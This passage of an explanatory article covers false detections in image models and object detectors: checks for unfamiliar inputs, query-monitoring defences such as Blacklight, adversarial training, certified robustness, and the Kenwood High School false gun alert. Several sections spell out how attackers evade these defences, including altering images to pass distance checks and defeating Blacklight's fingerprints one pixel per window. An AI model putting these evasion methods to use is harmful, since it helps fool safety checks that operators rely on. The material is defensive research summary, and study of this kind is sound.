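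These results mean that most false detections in a labelling service come from objects that resemble a class it was trained on. A zebra may be labelled "horse", whereas a camel that the detector ignores produces no false detection. Lee and colleagues show a zebra that passed both PLUM and the single threshold. For a car, missing the camel is at least as dangerous as mislabelling the zebra, and a measure that evaluates the detector's boxes cannot recover an object that has no box.

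One way to find ignored objects is to train the detector to box anything unusual. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used an image generator to insert objects such as penguins into street scenes and trained a detector to report them as "unknown". On a test set of road obstacles, their detector found 474 of 557, while one trained by the method of Du and colleagues found 16. But it also drew 471 false boxes, compared with 17 for the other detector. About half of its reports of unknown objects were therefore wrong, rising to three quarters on web photographs of stranger scenes.

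### Asking a second model

Another approach is to ask a model with much broader knowledge whether it agrees. Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, used SAM 3, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. The detector returns its boxes and labels, for example a box labelled "cow".
2. The software gives SAM 3 the same image and the prompt "cow".
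3. It keeps the detector's box if SAM 3 returns a box for "cow" with a high enough score and an overlap of at least 0.2. Otherwise it marks the object as unfamiliar.

If the detector has labelled an elephant as a cow, SAM 3 should find no cow in the box, and the software rejects the box. SAM 3 needs no further training, and the detector can be of any type.

The main test used a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, with 400 images from that collection and 400 from MS-COCO. The researchers set the threshold to keep 95% of the boxes that counted as familiar, so the software wrongly rejected 5.00% of them. At that threshold, it wrongly accepted 6.56% of the boxes around unfamiliar objects, compared with 25.4% for the best earlier method that also needed no training on the task. When the unfamiliar objects came from OpenImages, it wrongly accepted 16.5%.

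Görnhardt and colleagues found that 4.73 of the 5 percentage points rejected were the detector's own mistakes, such as a wrong label or a box with nothing in it. The test counted these rejections as wrong because the detections came from familiar images. Only 0.27 points were real, correctly labelled objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm. An operator would therefore want nearly all of the rejections, since they removed false detections.

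In one published failure, SAM 3 did not confirm a "chair" that was closer to an armchair, so the software rejected a correct box. In another, the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant", and SAM 3 confirmed it. In a third, from OpenImages, both models found a bottle that was clearly there, but the test counted this as an error because the image was supposed to contain no known objects. Görnhardt and colleagues saw this problem more often in OpenImages than elsewhere, which may partly explain the higher error rate there.

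Real photographs often show known and unknown objects side by side. When the researchers included such photographs by using all the MS-COCO validation images, the share of unfamiliar objects wrongly accepted rose to 16.2%. Small objects were wrongly accepted more often than large ones, at 21.7% compared with 3.7% in the main test.

The check took about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, in addition to the detector's own time. That is acceptable for uploaded photographs but too slow to check every frame of a video at 30 frames per second.

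A second model helps only if it does not make the same mistake. SAM 3 would probably confirm a "person" in a mirror or on a poster, although the study did not test such images.

### Images altered to look familiar

All four measures use only the model's features or logits. If someone alters a picture until its features match those of a cat photograph, every measure gives it the same value as the cat photograph. An attack that aims for a false label already moves a picture's features part of the way towards those of images with that label.

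A check based on the highest softmax score is the easiest to defeat, because a successful attack raises that score by design. In the experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, unfamiliar images altered to get the label "cat" scored as high as familiar ones, so a threshold low enough to keep most familiar images would also have accepted the typical altered image.

An attacker can raise a softmax score by lowering the other labels' logits, but this does not raise the log-sum-exp of the logits, which the energy measure uses. To pass the energy check, the attacker only has to raise the wanted label's logit above the threshold, because the log-sum-exp is never below the largest logit.

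Distances can catch an attacker who does not know about them, because an altered image may get the wanted label while its features remain unlike those of any training image. An attacker who does know can include the distance in the calculation and search for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$-\log p_T(\tilde{x}) + \lambda\, M(\tilde{x})$$

within the perturbation budget. The first term falls as the score of the wanted label $T$ rises, and the second falls as the features approach a class average. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts.

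The 2018 method for measuring distance to class averages even contains the necessary step. Before its final measurement, it changes every image slightly in the direction that reduces the distance:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

One detection method measures how far an image is from the training images, after first altering it slightly to reduce that distance. It makes this change once, presumably because familiar images respond more strongly than unfamiliar ones. An attacker can repeat the change until the image passes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) examined attacks on this distance and on a variant of it, and concluded that even strong measures are vulnerable.

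These calculations require the model's gradients, which customers of a cloud service do not have, but a transfer attack may achieve the same result without them. Jia and colleagues' method makes an image's features resemble those of an everyday photograph in several encoders at once. A service that judged familiarity from similar features would probably accept the altered image, although their study did not test this.

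### What is unfamiliar to a vision-language model?

So far, "unfamiliar" has meant that the model's training data did not include such images and that the correct answer is not on its list of labels. The two usually go together, but a vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so only the first meaning can apply to it. Operators of commercial models generally cannot check whether the training data included such images, because developers generally do not publish them.

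SAM3-O2D2 uses only the second meaning. SAM 3's training images probably included many elephants and pineapples, which count as unfamiliar only because they are not on the detector's list. An operator can create a similar list for a vision-language model by asking whether a picture shows a shoe, a bag or neither. The model can then answer "neither", but it may not do so when it should. The searches by Augustin and colleagues showed that models often answer "yes" when an object is absent.

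Asking a detector directly for unknown objects is harder. Some detectors accept any text as a label, but Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues point out that the output of these detectors depends on the prompt, and nobody can name an unknown object in advance. A prompt such as "unusual object" doesn't specify what counts as usual, so that depends on the model.

The four measures are also hard to apply to vision-language models. The logits of such a model correspond to tokens, so a low log-sum-exp may reflect an unusual sentence as much as an unusual picture. The distance measures need training images that the operator does not have.

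An operator can instead compare new images with their own. A shop could take 10,000 product photographs on which it has tested the model, extract their features with a freely available encoder, and measure the distance from each photograph to its nearest neighbour. It could then set the threshold at the 9,500th smallest distance. A new upload beyond this threshold differs from everything in the shop's tests, so the accuracy measured in those tests is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is correct, even if the vision-language model was trained on similar images.

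## Which defences work against deliberate attacks?

An attacker who makes an image look familiar can pass the checks in the previous section, so operators also need defences against deliberate attacks. Operators can interrupt the attacker's search for a misleading image, or use a model that reacts less to small changes. For very small changes, it is possible to prove that the label will stay the same. Query attacks are easier to obstruct than transfer attacks.

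### Fingerprints of past images

A service that remembers recent uploads can notice the long series of similar images in a query attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing a short vector for each image an account sends. A neural network calculates the vectors, and its training minimises

$$\|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max\big(0,\ m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2\big)$$

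Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the vectors of an image and a slightly altered copy, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are those of two different images. The first term pulls copies together, and the second separates different images until they are at least $m$ apart. Comparing the pixels directly would work less well, because a slight rotation changes many pixel values.

The software calculates each new image's average distance to the nearest stored vectors. If the average is below a threshold, the service bans the account, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker cannot tell which image triggered the ban. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of a collection of unrelated photographs.

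This method checks each account separately and clears the account's history after a detection, so an attacker can open a new account and continue from the last image. In *Blacklight*'s tests, the method flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, and attackers who kept opening accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Blacklight instead compares each image with recent images from all accounts, using fingerprints that it makes in four steps:

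1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, for example in steps of 50 levels.
2. It slides a window of fixed length across the rounded values.
3. It turns the contents of each window into a short code, using a one-way function that nobody can run backwards.
4. It keeps a small selection of the codes and counts how many match those of an earlier image.

Rounding in steps of 50 removes the difference between brightness values of 120 and 125, because both fall between 100 and 149. A change from 148 to 152 crosses the boundary at 150 and alters the code of every window that contains the value. But if the attacker makes only small changes, many windows keep their codes.

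In its developers' tests, Blacklight detected most kinds of attack within two to six queries. Rejecting the flagged queries lowered the attacks' success rate to 0%, even for attackers with many accounts. The service can delete the fingerprints every day or two to save space. An attacker could wait for each deletion, but at five undetected queries a day, a 20,000-query attack would take 11 years.

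### Innocent images that resemble each other

Fixed cameras also produce long series of similar images. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested how much this matters. They shuffled 5,000 ordinary images with 2,000 stills from video cameras and inserted the first 50 queries of simulated attacks. The table shows averages over five kinds of attack, using photographs from ImageNet.

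| Defence | Attack queries flagged | Innocent images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 54% | 0% |
| Lee, Fang and Chang's method | 100% | 6% |

(The paper also describes the last column as a share of all flagged images, but the two rates in each row would then have to add up to 100%.)

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the video stills. But stills made up only 29% of the innocent images, so Blacklight must also have flagged some ordinary photographs, probably ones with similar backgrounds. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed almost half of the attack queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that this trade-off is fundamental to such defences, and derive upper limits on the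 detection rate for a broad class of them.

Lee, Fang and Chang reduce the problem by using more evidence. Their software groups similar images, using a looser test than Blacklight's. Once a group has 15 images, the software examines how the score of one label changed from each image to the next. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. The researchers expected no such pattern in innocent images, so the software flags a group only if a standard statistical test shows that values in the series depend on earlier values.

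The shuffling made this easier, since it destroyed any pattern the video scores might have had. Scores from a real camera could drift too, for instance as the light fades in the evening. In a separate test, the researchers kept the frames in order and used 100 sequences of 50 stills. Their software flagged none, while Blacklight flagged 96. This is encouraging, but with only 100 sequences, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. A camera that sends one frame per second produces 1,728 such sequences a day, so a 3% rate would mean about 50 false alarms a day.

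The method needs little computing power. It processed about 30,000 queries in two and a half minutes on an ordinary processor, using less than 30 megabytes of memory. But at the same 6% false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million images a day would wrongly flag 60,000 of them, far too many for automatic bans.

### Attackers who know about the monitoring

An attacker can learn from a monitoring system's refusals. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) developed attacks in which the attacker first sends test images to find out how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then searches for a misleading image using changes of about that size. The researchers tried six such attacks on four monitoring systems, including Blacklight. For each system, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time. Changing the systems'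 settings did not stop the attacks.

Lee, Fang and Chang found an even simpler way to evade Blacklight. Their software changes one pixel value in each window by a full rounding step, for example from 120 to 170. This alters every window's code, although the other values stay the same. The attacker can work out the window length and step size by trial and error.

Their own method rounds values partly at random, so an attacker cannot predict which changes will alter a code. It withstood two attacks of the kind Feng and colleagues developed, each tested on 20 photographs with up to 50,000 queries per photograph. The result is less reassuring because the same two attacks succeeded against Blacklight on only 35% and 55% of the photographs, which makes them weaker than the best attack by Feng and colleagues.

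Chen and colleagues point out that monitoring cannot detect a transfer attack that arrives as one image. Even perfect monitoring would not have stopped the attack by Jia and colleagues.

### Query limits and less detailed scores

A limit on queries works without fingerprints. If each account may send 1,000 images a day, LabSix's attack on Google, which used roughly 20,000 queries, would take about 20 days with one account or one day with 20 accounts. The limit is more effective if accounts are harder to open, for example because each needs a valid credit card. It also restricts honest customers with many photographs, so the operator may have to grant exceptions, which attackers can request too.

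Rounding the scores a service returns makes an attacker's search less precise but does not prevent it. In the earlier two-pixel example, the attacker compared scores of 0.302 and 0.298. If the service rounds to whole percentages, both become 30% and the attacker learns nothing from the comparison. But if the attacker adds noise ten times as strong, the scores become about 0.32 and 0.28, which still differ after rounding.

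Hiding all the scores protects a service less than the older results suggest. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries when the service returned only labels. HopSkipJump, a later attack, also uses only labels. It repeatedly halves the distance between two pictures to find the point at which the label changes, then estimates which direction to move in from there. According to Lee, Fang and Chang, it needs about 20,000 to 24,000 queries. Part of the difference is that they counted any wrong label as a success, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had to produce a chosen one. Still, an operator should not rely on hidden scores to make query attacks impractical.

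### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for a training image, $y$ for its correct answer and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. For each batch, the software first attacks the current model by altering the images to raise its loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. If a faint pattern makes the model report a dog, the attack will add that pattern to pictures without dogs, and the model has to learn to ignore it.

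With ten steps of the inner attack per batch, training takes about eleven times as many calculations. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this extra work by using each calculation to improve both the attack and the model, so training took about as long as usual.

They combined visible patches on objects with faint changes of at most 4 levels across the whole image. They then tested the detector against a printed patch and two clothing patterns that hide the wearer. The table shows average precision for detecting people. The ordinary photographs in the first row are the ones the researchers used for the patch attack.

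| Test | Standard detector | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Printed patch | 37.3% | 77.6% |
| First clothing pattern | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| Second clothing pattern | 0.3% | 56.4% |

The training included neither clothing pattern, so some of the protection carried over to new attacks. But this depended on the mixture. When Li and colleagues trained with square patches alone, the detector reached only 35.4% against the printed patch, no better than the standard detector, and less than 2% against the clothing. All three attacks hide people who are present, so these figures do not measure protection against false detections.

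Adversarial training may also help against transfer attacks, because it changes the model instead of looking for suspicious queries. Chen and colleagues recommended a version that trains on adversarial images made using several other models, and combined it with their monitoring. But transfer attacks were much weaker in 2019, and no one has published a test of that version against the attacks of 2026. Customers who rent a commercial vision-language model also cannot retrain it.

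### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another approach builds the limit into the model. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if, for every image $x$ and every change $\delta$,

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

The length $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If $L$ is 1, a change of length 0.5 can move the output by at most 0.5.

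The constants of successive layers multiply, so if each of 20 layers can double a difference, the whole network could enlarge it about a million times. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SSD, a 2016 object detector, so that almost every layer has a constant of 1. The software keeps each of these layers from stretching or shrinking its input much in any direction, because simply shrinking the weights would also have weakened useful signals. The layers that calculate box positions remain unrestricted.

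Unlike Li and colleagues, they included an attack that creates false objects. The attacker had full access to each detector. The table shows average precision before and after this attack.

| Images | Budget (length of $\delta$) | Standard SSD, before → after | LipSSD, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 3 | 78.7% → 1.9% | 56.6% → 41.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1 | 79.8% → 21.1% | 76.8% → 74.0% |
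| Driving scenes | 3 | 79.8% → 5.7% | 76.8% → 46.3% |
| Airport runways | 1 | 95.1% → 4.3% | 94.8% → 45.8% |

LipSSD lost little ordinary accuracy on runways and driving scenes, but it lost 22 percentage points on everyday objects, which would be unacceptable for most services. A less strict version lost about 14 points but reached only 24.1% under attack.

The researchers also tried adversarial training on the everyday objects. It raised the standard SSD's average precision under the object-creating attack, now with a budget of 5, from 0.7% to 32.6%, although the training had not included this attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.7% to 64.1%. Combining adversarial training with the less strict version of LipSSD gave 36.2% under attack and 61.2% on unaltered images.

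These budgets are small. The everyday images had 300 × 300 pixels, or 270,000 values, so a length of 3 allows an average change of only about 1.5 of 255 levels. A change of 16 levels in every value, the usual budget for transfer attacks, has a length of about 33. The driving scenes were much larger, so a length of 1 corresponds to 0.14 levels per value. An attacker can make a stronger change by concentrating it in one place, but LipSSD's results still provide little evidence about attacks with the usual budget.

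Average precision is also an indirect measure of false detections. It falls when false boxes score higher than correct ones, but it does not show how many false boxes there are. An operator would need to count the false boxes per image at the threshold the service uses.

Lébé and colleagues showed only a few examples, but these suggest that the restriction has the intended effect. Patterns that created false objects in the standard detector mostly looked like random noise, while those that worked against LipSSD tended to contain structures that resembled cars or runways. An attacker who has to draw something like a car is more likely to attract attention.

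Training takes about twice as long, but the finished detector runs as fast as the original. The method does not yet work for transformers, the type of network behind many newer detectors and most vision-language models, because nobody has found a good way to limit their central component.

### Defences that only recover hidden objects

Many defences for detectors deal with missed objects, and their success rates can easily give the wrong impression. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a defence for cars that creates ten slightly different versions of a detector for every frame. A patch that hides a stop sign from one version often fails against another. On one set of stop signs, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 19.5%.

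Wu and colleagues state that AdROD does not address attacks that create fake objects. The software adds the boxes found by the ten versions to those of the original detector, so if the original detects a pedestrian who isn't there, that false detection stays in the output even when none of the versions makes it. The software also keeps some low-scoring boxes on which the versions disagree, since disagreement often means that a patch is hiding a real object. A false object detected by only some versions would cause disagreement too, so AdROD might add it to the output.

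Running all ten versions lowers the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second on a computer meant for vehicles. A faster mode runs them only when an object the car was tracking suddenly disappears, so a projected pedestrian that suddenly appears would not trigger them.

### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical proof. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most frequent label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and $p_B$ the probability of the next most likely one. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, no change shorter than

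$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big]$$

can alter the result. The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a certain number of standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28.

The formula comes from the largest effect an attacker can have on the two probabilities. A change of length $d$ shifts all the noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the first probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ and raises the second to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. The two become equal when $d = R$, so the original label remains the most probable for any shorter change.

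With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could lower the first probability to about 75% and raise the second to 25%, which would leave the label as it was. But a change of 16/255 in every value of a 224-pixel colour image has a length of

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3} \approx 24$$

This is 38 times the guaranteed radius. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly, alters each value by less than half a brightness level. Stronger noise gives a larger radius, but noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ already has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. For a radius of 24 with the same probabilities, $\sigma$ would have to be 19, and nothing in the picture would be recognisable.

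The guarantee also covers only whether small alterations could change the label, which may itself be wrong. If the model labels an empty hillside "sheep" in 90% of the noisy copies, the proof applies to "sheep". It doesn't protect against bath bombs, phantoms or other images that mislead the model without a small alteration.

Estimating the probabilities requires many runs of the model. One version for object detectors used 2,000 runs per image, according to Lébé and colleagues. At 25 milliseconds per run, an image takes 50 seconds, which might be acceptable for an occasional important photograph but is too slow for a car.

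### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most published defences make earlier attacks less successful. This is weak evidence that they will stop future attacks, because an attacker who learns how a defence works can design a new attack around it. Operators should assume that attackers will do this, since many defences are described in public papers and attackers can work out others from the service's answers.

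Defensive distillation lowered an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network, according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues. It did this by making the gradients about $10^{30}$ times smaller, which leaves an attacker who follows gradients with almost nothing to follow. This good result can be deceptive, because misleading images may still exist nearby, and an attacker can look for them in other ways, for example with a surrogate model. *Blacklight* includes distillation in a list of defences and says that later attacks defeated nearly all of them.

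Blacklight's developers tested it against several countermeasures, including an idealised attacker with perfect gradients, and concluded that it was robust. Three years later, Feng and colleagues defeated this defence too, using attacks that the developers had not tried.

Li and colleagues tested ten other detector defences against attackers who knew about them. Against the two clothing patterns, none kept average precision above 6%. One of the defences smooths areas with sharp changes in brightness, which are typical of printed patches, but an attacker who knows about the smoothing can design a patch that survives it. Against the printed patch, average precision was 24.1% with this defence and 37.3% with no defence.

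A test can also make a defence look stronger than it is because the simulated attack is too weak. When Wu and colleagues gave simulated attackers knowledge of AdROD, the highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for an attacker without this knowledge. But when the informed attackers optimised their patches against ten copies of the defence instead of two, the rate fell to 15.3%. Attackers can ignore extra information, so they should never do worse than attackers without it. The search had probably not found the best patches, and a more persistent attacker might do better. Testers can check for this problem by increasing the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds almost every time. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty.

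No defence covers every kind of input. The table includes the main ones from earlier sections.

| Defence | Inputs it addresses | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | Ordinary images that mislead the model | New training images; may miss small objects | Retrained model still wrong on over half of a hard test set |
| Rejecting unfamiliar images | Images unlike the training data | Refuses some familiar images | Images altered to look familiar |
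| Input cleaning | Fine alterations | May erase small objects | Broad alterations |
| Query monitoring | Series of similar queries | False alarms, especially on video | Attackers who adapt; transfer attacks |
| Query limits | Long searches | Restricts honest customers | Many accounts; transfer attacks |
| Less detailed scores | Searches that use scores | Customers cannot set precise thresholds | Attacks that use only labels |
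| Adversarial training | Alterations like those in training | Extra training; often lower accuracy | Larger or different alterations |
| LipSSD | Small alterations, including those that create objects | Twice the training time; lower accuracy on everyday objects | Accuracy drops as alterations grow |
| AdROD | Patches that hide real objects | Up to 13 times the processing | Does not address created objects |
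| Randomised smoothing | Alterations shorter than $R$ | Up to thousands of runs per image | Usual attack budgets far exceed $R$ |

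## What should happen between a detection and an action?

No combination of these defences stops every false detection, so an operator also has to plan what people do when one gets through. On 20 October 2025, software reported a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where a student had a crisp packet but no weapon. Officials recognised the mistake within two minutes, but police officers still arrived 17 minutes later, some with guns drawn, and handcuffed the student.

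### The alarm at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use a program from Omnilert that searches security camera images for guns. When it flags a possible gun, Omnilert's reviewers look at the image and decide whether to forward it to the district's trained safety staff. Those staff then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

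Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on the case in November 2025. On 17 November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has ruled on their allegations. The dispatch time below comes from the lawsuit, and all other times come from the district.

| Time | Event |
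|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert after its reviewers approve the image |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers (alleged) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The failure occurred after the alert was cancelled and before the principal made her report. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the text message about the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds. The students allege in their complaint that she overrode the cancellation. The district says she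 did not know about it, and the inspector general's account supports the district.

WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* quotes a statement from Omnilert saying that everyone who received the alert was told of the cancellation. But sending a message does not ensure that anyone reads it. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and nobody stopped the response.

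The school's officer and the precinct could each have asked the safety office whether the alert was still active. The safety office calls the police when it validates an alert, so the lack of a call after 13 minutes was a reason to check. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent the officer a screenshot. Unlike a link, a screenshot cannot show that staff have since cancelled the alert.

Her doubts may also not have reached the officers. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing Ars Technica, reports that she wrote the object "might not" be a weapon. But the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The lawsuit also claims that the officers had the picture but did not look at it properly before they drew their guns.

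### Crisp packet or hand movement?

The inspector general found that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat", although most headlines said that the software mistook crisps for a gun. It reacted to the student's hand movement, including the hand's position and angle. He was holding an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews (2026) adds in *What is Omnilalert?* that, according to the same investigation, the object's reflective properties contributed.

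Omnilert had earlier blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way the student held it, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. These explanations could all be true, because a detector scores a region that contains both the hand and the object. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the software on edited copies of the picture, with the packet covered or the hand moved, much as Owen and Chang did when they erased the mirror's frame.

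The district had warned students not to bring objects to school that look like weapons. If the angle of the hand is the main trigger, a phone or a wallet could cause the same alert, and the warning would not help prevent it.

Outsiders cannot judge how understandable the mistake was, because Omnilert has declined to publish the image. Its spokesman said the image still looks like a gun to most people. The student, Taki Allen, said police showed it to him and that it looked like a bag of chips.

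The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. Software that does not use race can still make more errors for one group, for instance if skin colour affects the contrast between a hand and an object. Settling the question would require comparing false alarms between groups under similar conditions.

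### A clarinet in Florida and a gun in Nashville

In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a system from ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, reported a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes also has people check each image before alerting a school or the police, but Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, so the student may have held the clarinet like one. Nothing suggests that anyone at either school was trying to fool the software.

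At both schools, Omnilert's reviewers approved a false detection. A reviewer who sees only the flagged image has no more information than the software used, and may also mistake a blurred object for a gun. Baltimore County's officials also received a short video and the camera's location, which may be why they recognised the mistake when the reviewers had not.

The opposite error occurred at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025. A 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing another student and then himself. The school used Omnilert's software, which did not report the gun. According to Futurism, Omnilert's chief executive said the weapon had not been visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system".

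Omnilert later gave the magazine Undark a slightly different account, saying that there were cameras at the location but that the gun was not in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". It has since recommended that schools turn the software on for every suitable camera, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. A survivor sued the company in May 2026, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed how much its system depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility.

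If Omnilert's explanation is correct, a lower threshold would not have helped at Antioch, because the software cannot detect a gun that does not appear in its images. A lower threshold would only have produced more false alarms elsewhere. Better camera coverage might have helped, and critics told Undark that a metal detector would probably have found the gun.

### How accurate are these systems?

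Criminologist Beidi Dong told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real schools. Jacobs writes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false-positive rate and that few independent evaluations exist. The district that includes Oviedo pays $250,000 for the system but would not say whether it has ever stopped a real threat.

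According to Matthews, the inspector general's report found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that the service forwarded over two years required a call to the police. At these rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

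The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some of those alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the figures do not give the exact precision. The figures also cannot show how many real guns the software missed. Measuring that would take staged tests in which people carry unloaded or replica guns past the cameras at different distances and in different light.

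A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he meant forwarded alerts, the software flags about 300 objects a day. Across the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's report, that is roughly one per camera per month. Guns are so rare that almost every alert is false, even though few people would call one a month a high error rate for a camera that runs all day.

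### Different thresholds for different actions

How sure an operator should be before acting depends on the cost of each error. Let $p$ be the probability that the gun is real, $C_f$ the cost of acting when there is no gun, and $C_m$ the cost of not acting when there is one. Acting is the better choice if

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If ignoring a real gun is a million times as bad as wasting a reviewer's time, a reviewer should look at any image with more than a one-in-a-million chance of showing a gun. This supports Omnilert's policy of sending anything that could be a firearm to a human reviewer.

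Sending armed police should require a higher threshold. If ignoring a real gun is 50 times as bad as sending armed officers to an innocent student, the threshold is about a 2% chance that the gun is real. Fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts needed the police, so sending officers to all of them would be wrong. Someone who thinks the ratio is 1,000 to 1 would get a threshold of 0.1% and might send officers every time.

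A school could lock its doors as soon as it receives an alert and call armed officers only after someone has validated it. Officials at Kenwood took two minutes to cancel their alert, so waiting for validation might delay the police by about two minutes. Such a delay can matter a great deal, since the shooting at Antioch lasted 17 seconds. Locking the doors at once can also frighten children over a false detection, as in Oviedo, where a school locked down because a clarinet was mistaken for a weapon.

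The formula uses the probability that an alert is correct, not the software's score, which was 90% at Kenwood according to the lawsuit. An operator can estimate that probability by checking how often past alerts with similar scores were correct.

Amazon recommends a 99% threshold for face matching in public safety, but gun detection may need a different number. A 99% threshold would have discarded the Kenwood alert, but it might also have missed some real guns. Amazon's terms for Rekognition include another rule that applies more widely. When police use a face match for a decision that could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must make that decision after examining the evidence independently. A police officer who receives only the words "person with a weapon" has no evidence to examine, so whoever sends the alert should include the original image, the video and the reason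 for any doubt.

### Confirmation and cancellation

A second image is useful only if it could show that the first was misleading. The next frame from the same camera will usually show the same hand at almost the same angle. A view from another camera, or several seconds of video in which the student eats from the packet, is better evidence. A metal detector does not depend on the camera's view, but one at the school's entrance could not have checked students waiting outside.

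Cancellations have to work nearly every time, because a district with many false alarms sends so many of them. At 12 alerts a day and 15 recipients per alert, Baltimore County would send about 66,000 cancellation messages a year. If recipients missed one in 30,000 of these messages and acted on the original alert, police would respond to about two cancelled alerts a year.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The app would help most if it displayed the word "cancelled" across the image, so that someone who zooms in still sees it. The district could also stop sending unvalidated alerts to principals, who have no part in validating them. This would have prevented the Kenwood response, but principals would learn of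 a real gun a minute or two later.

WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another finding, that the district loses control over the notifications once police are involved. People who hear about an alert from a principal or an officer are not on Omnilert's list, so they don't receive cancellations. A simple rule requiring the police dispatcher to call the safety office before sending anyone to an Omnilert alert would cover these people too.

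Training can help staff follow such rules, but a district also has to record who received it. Baltimore County told investigators that it had trained principals in person before turning the system on. It provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify this.

### Records of false alarms

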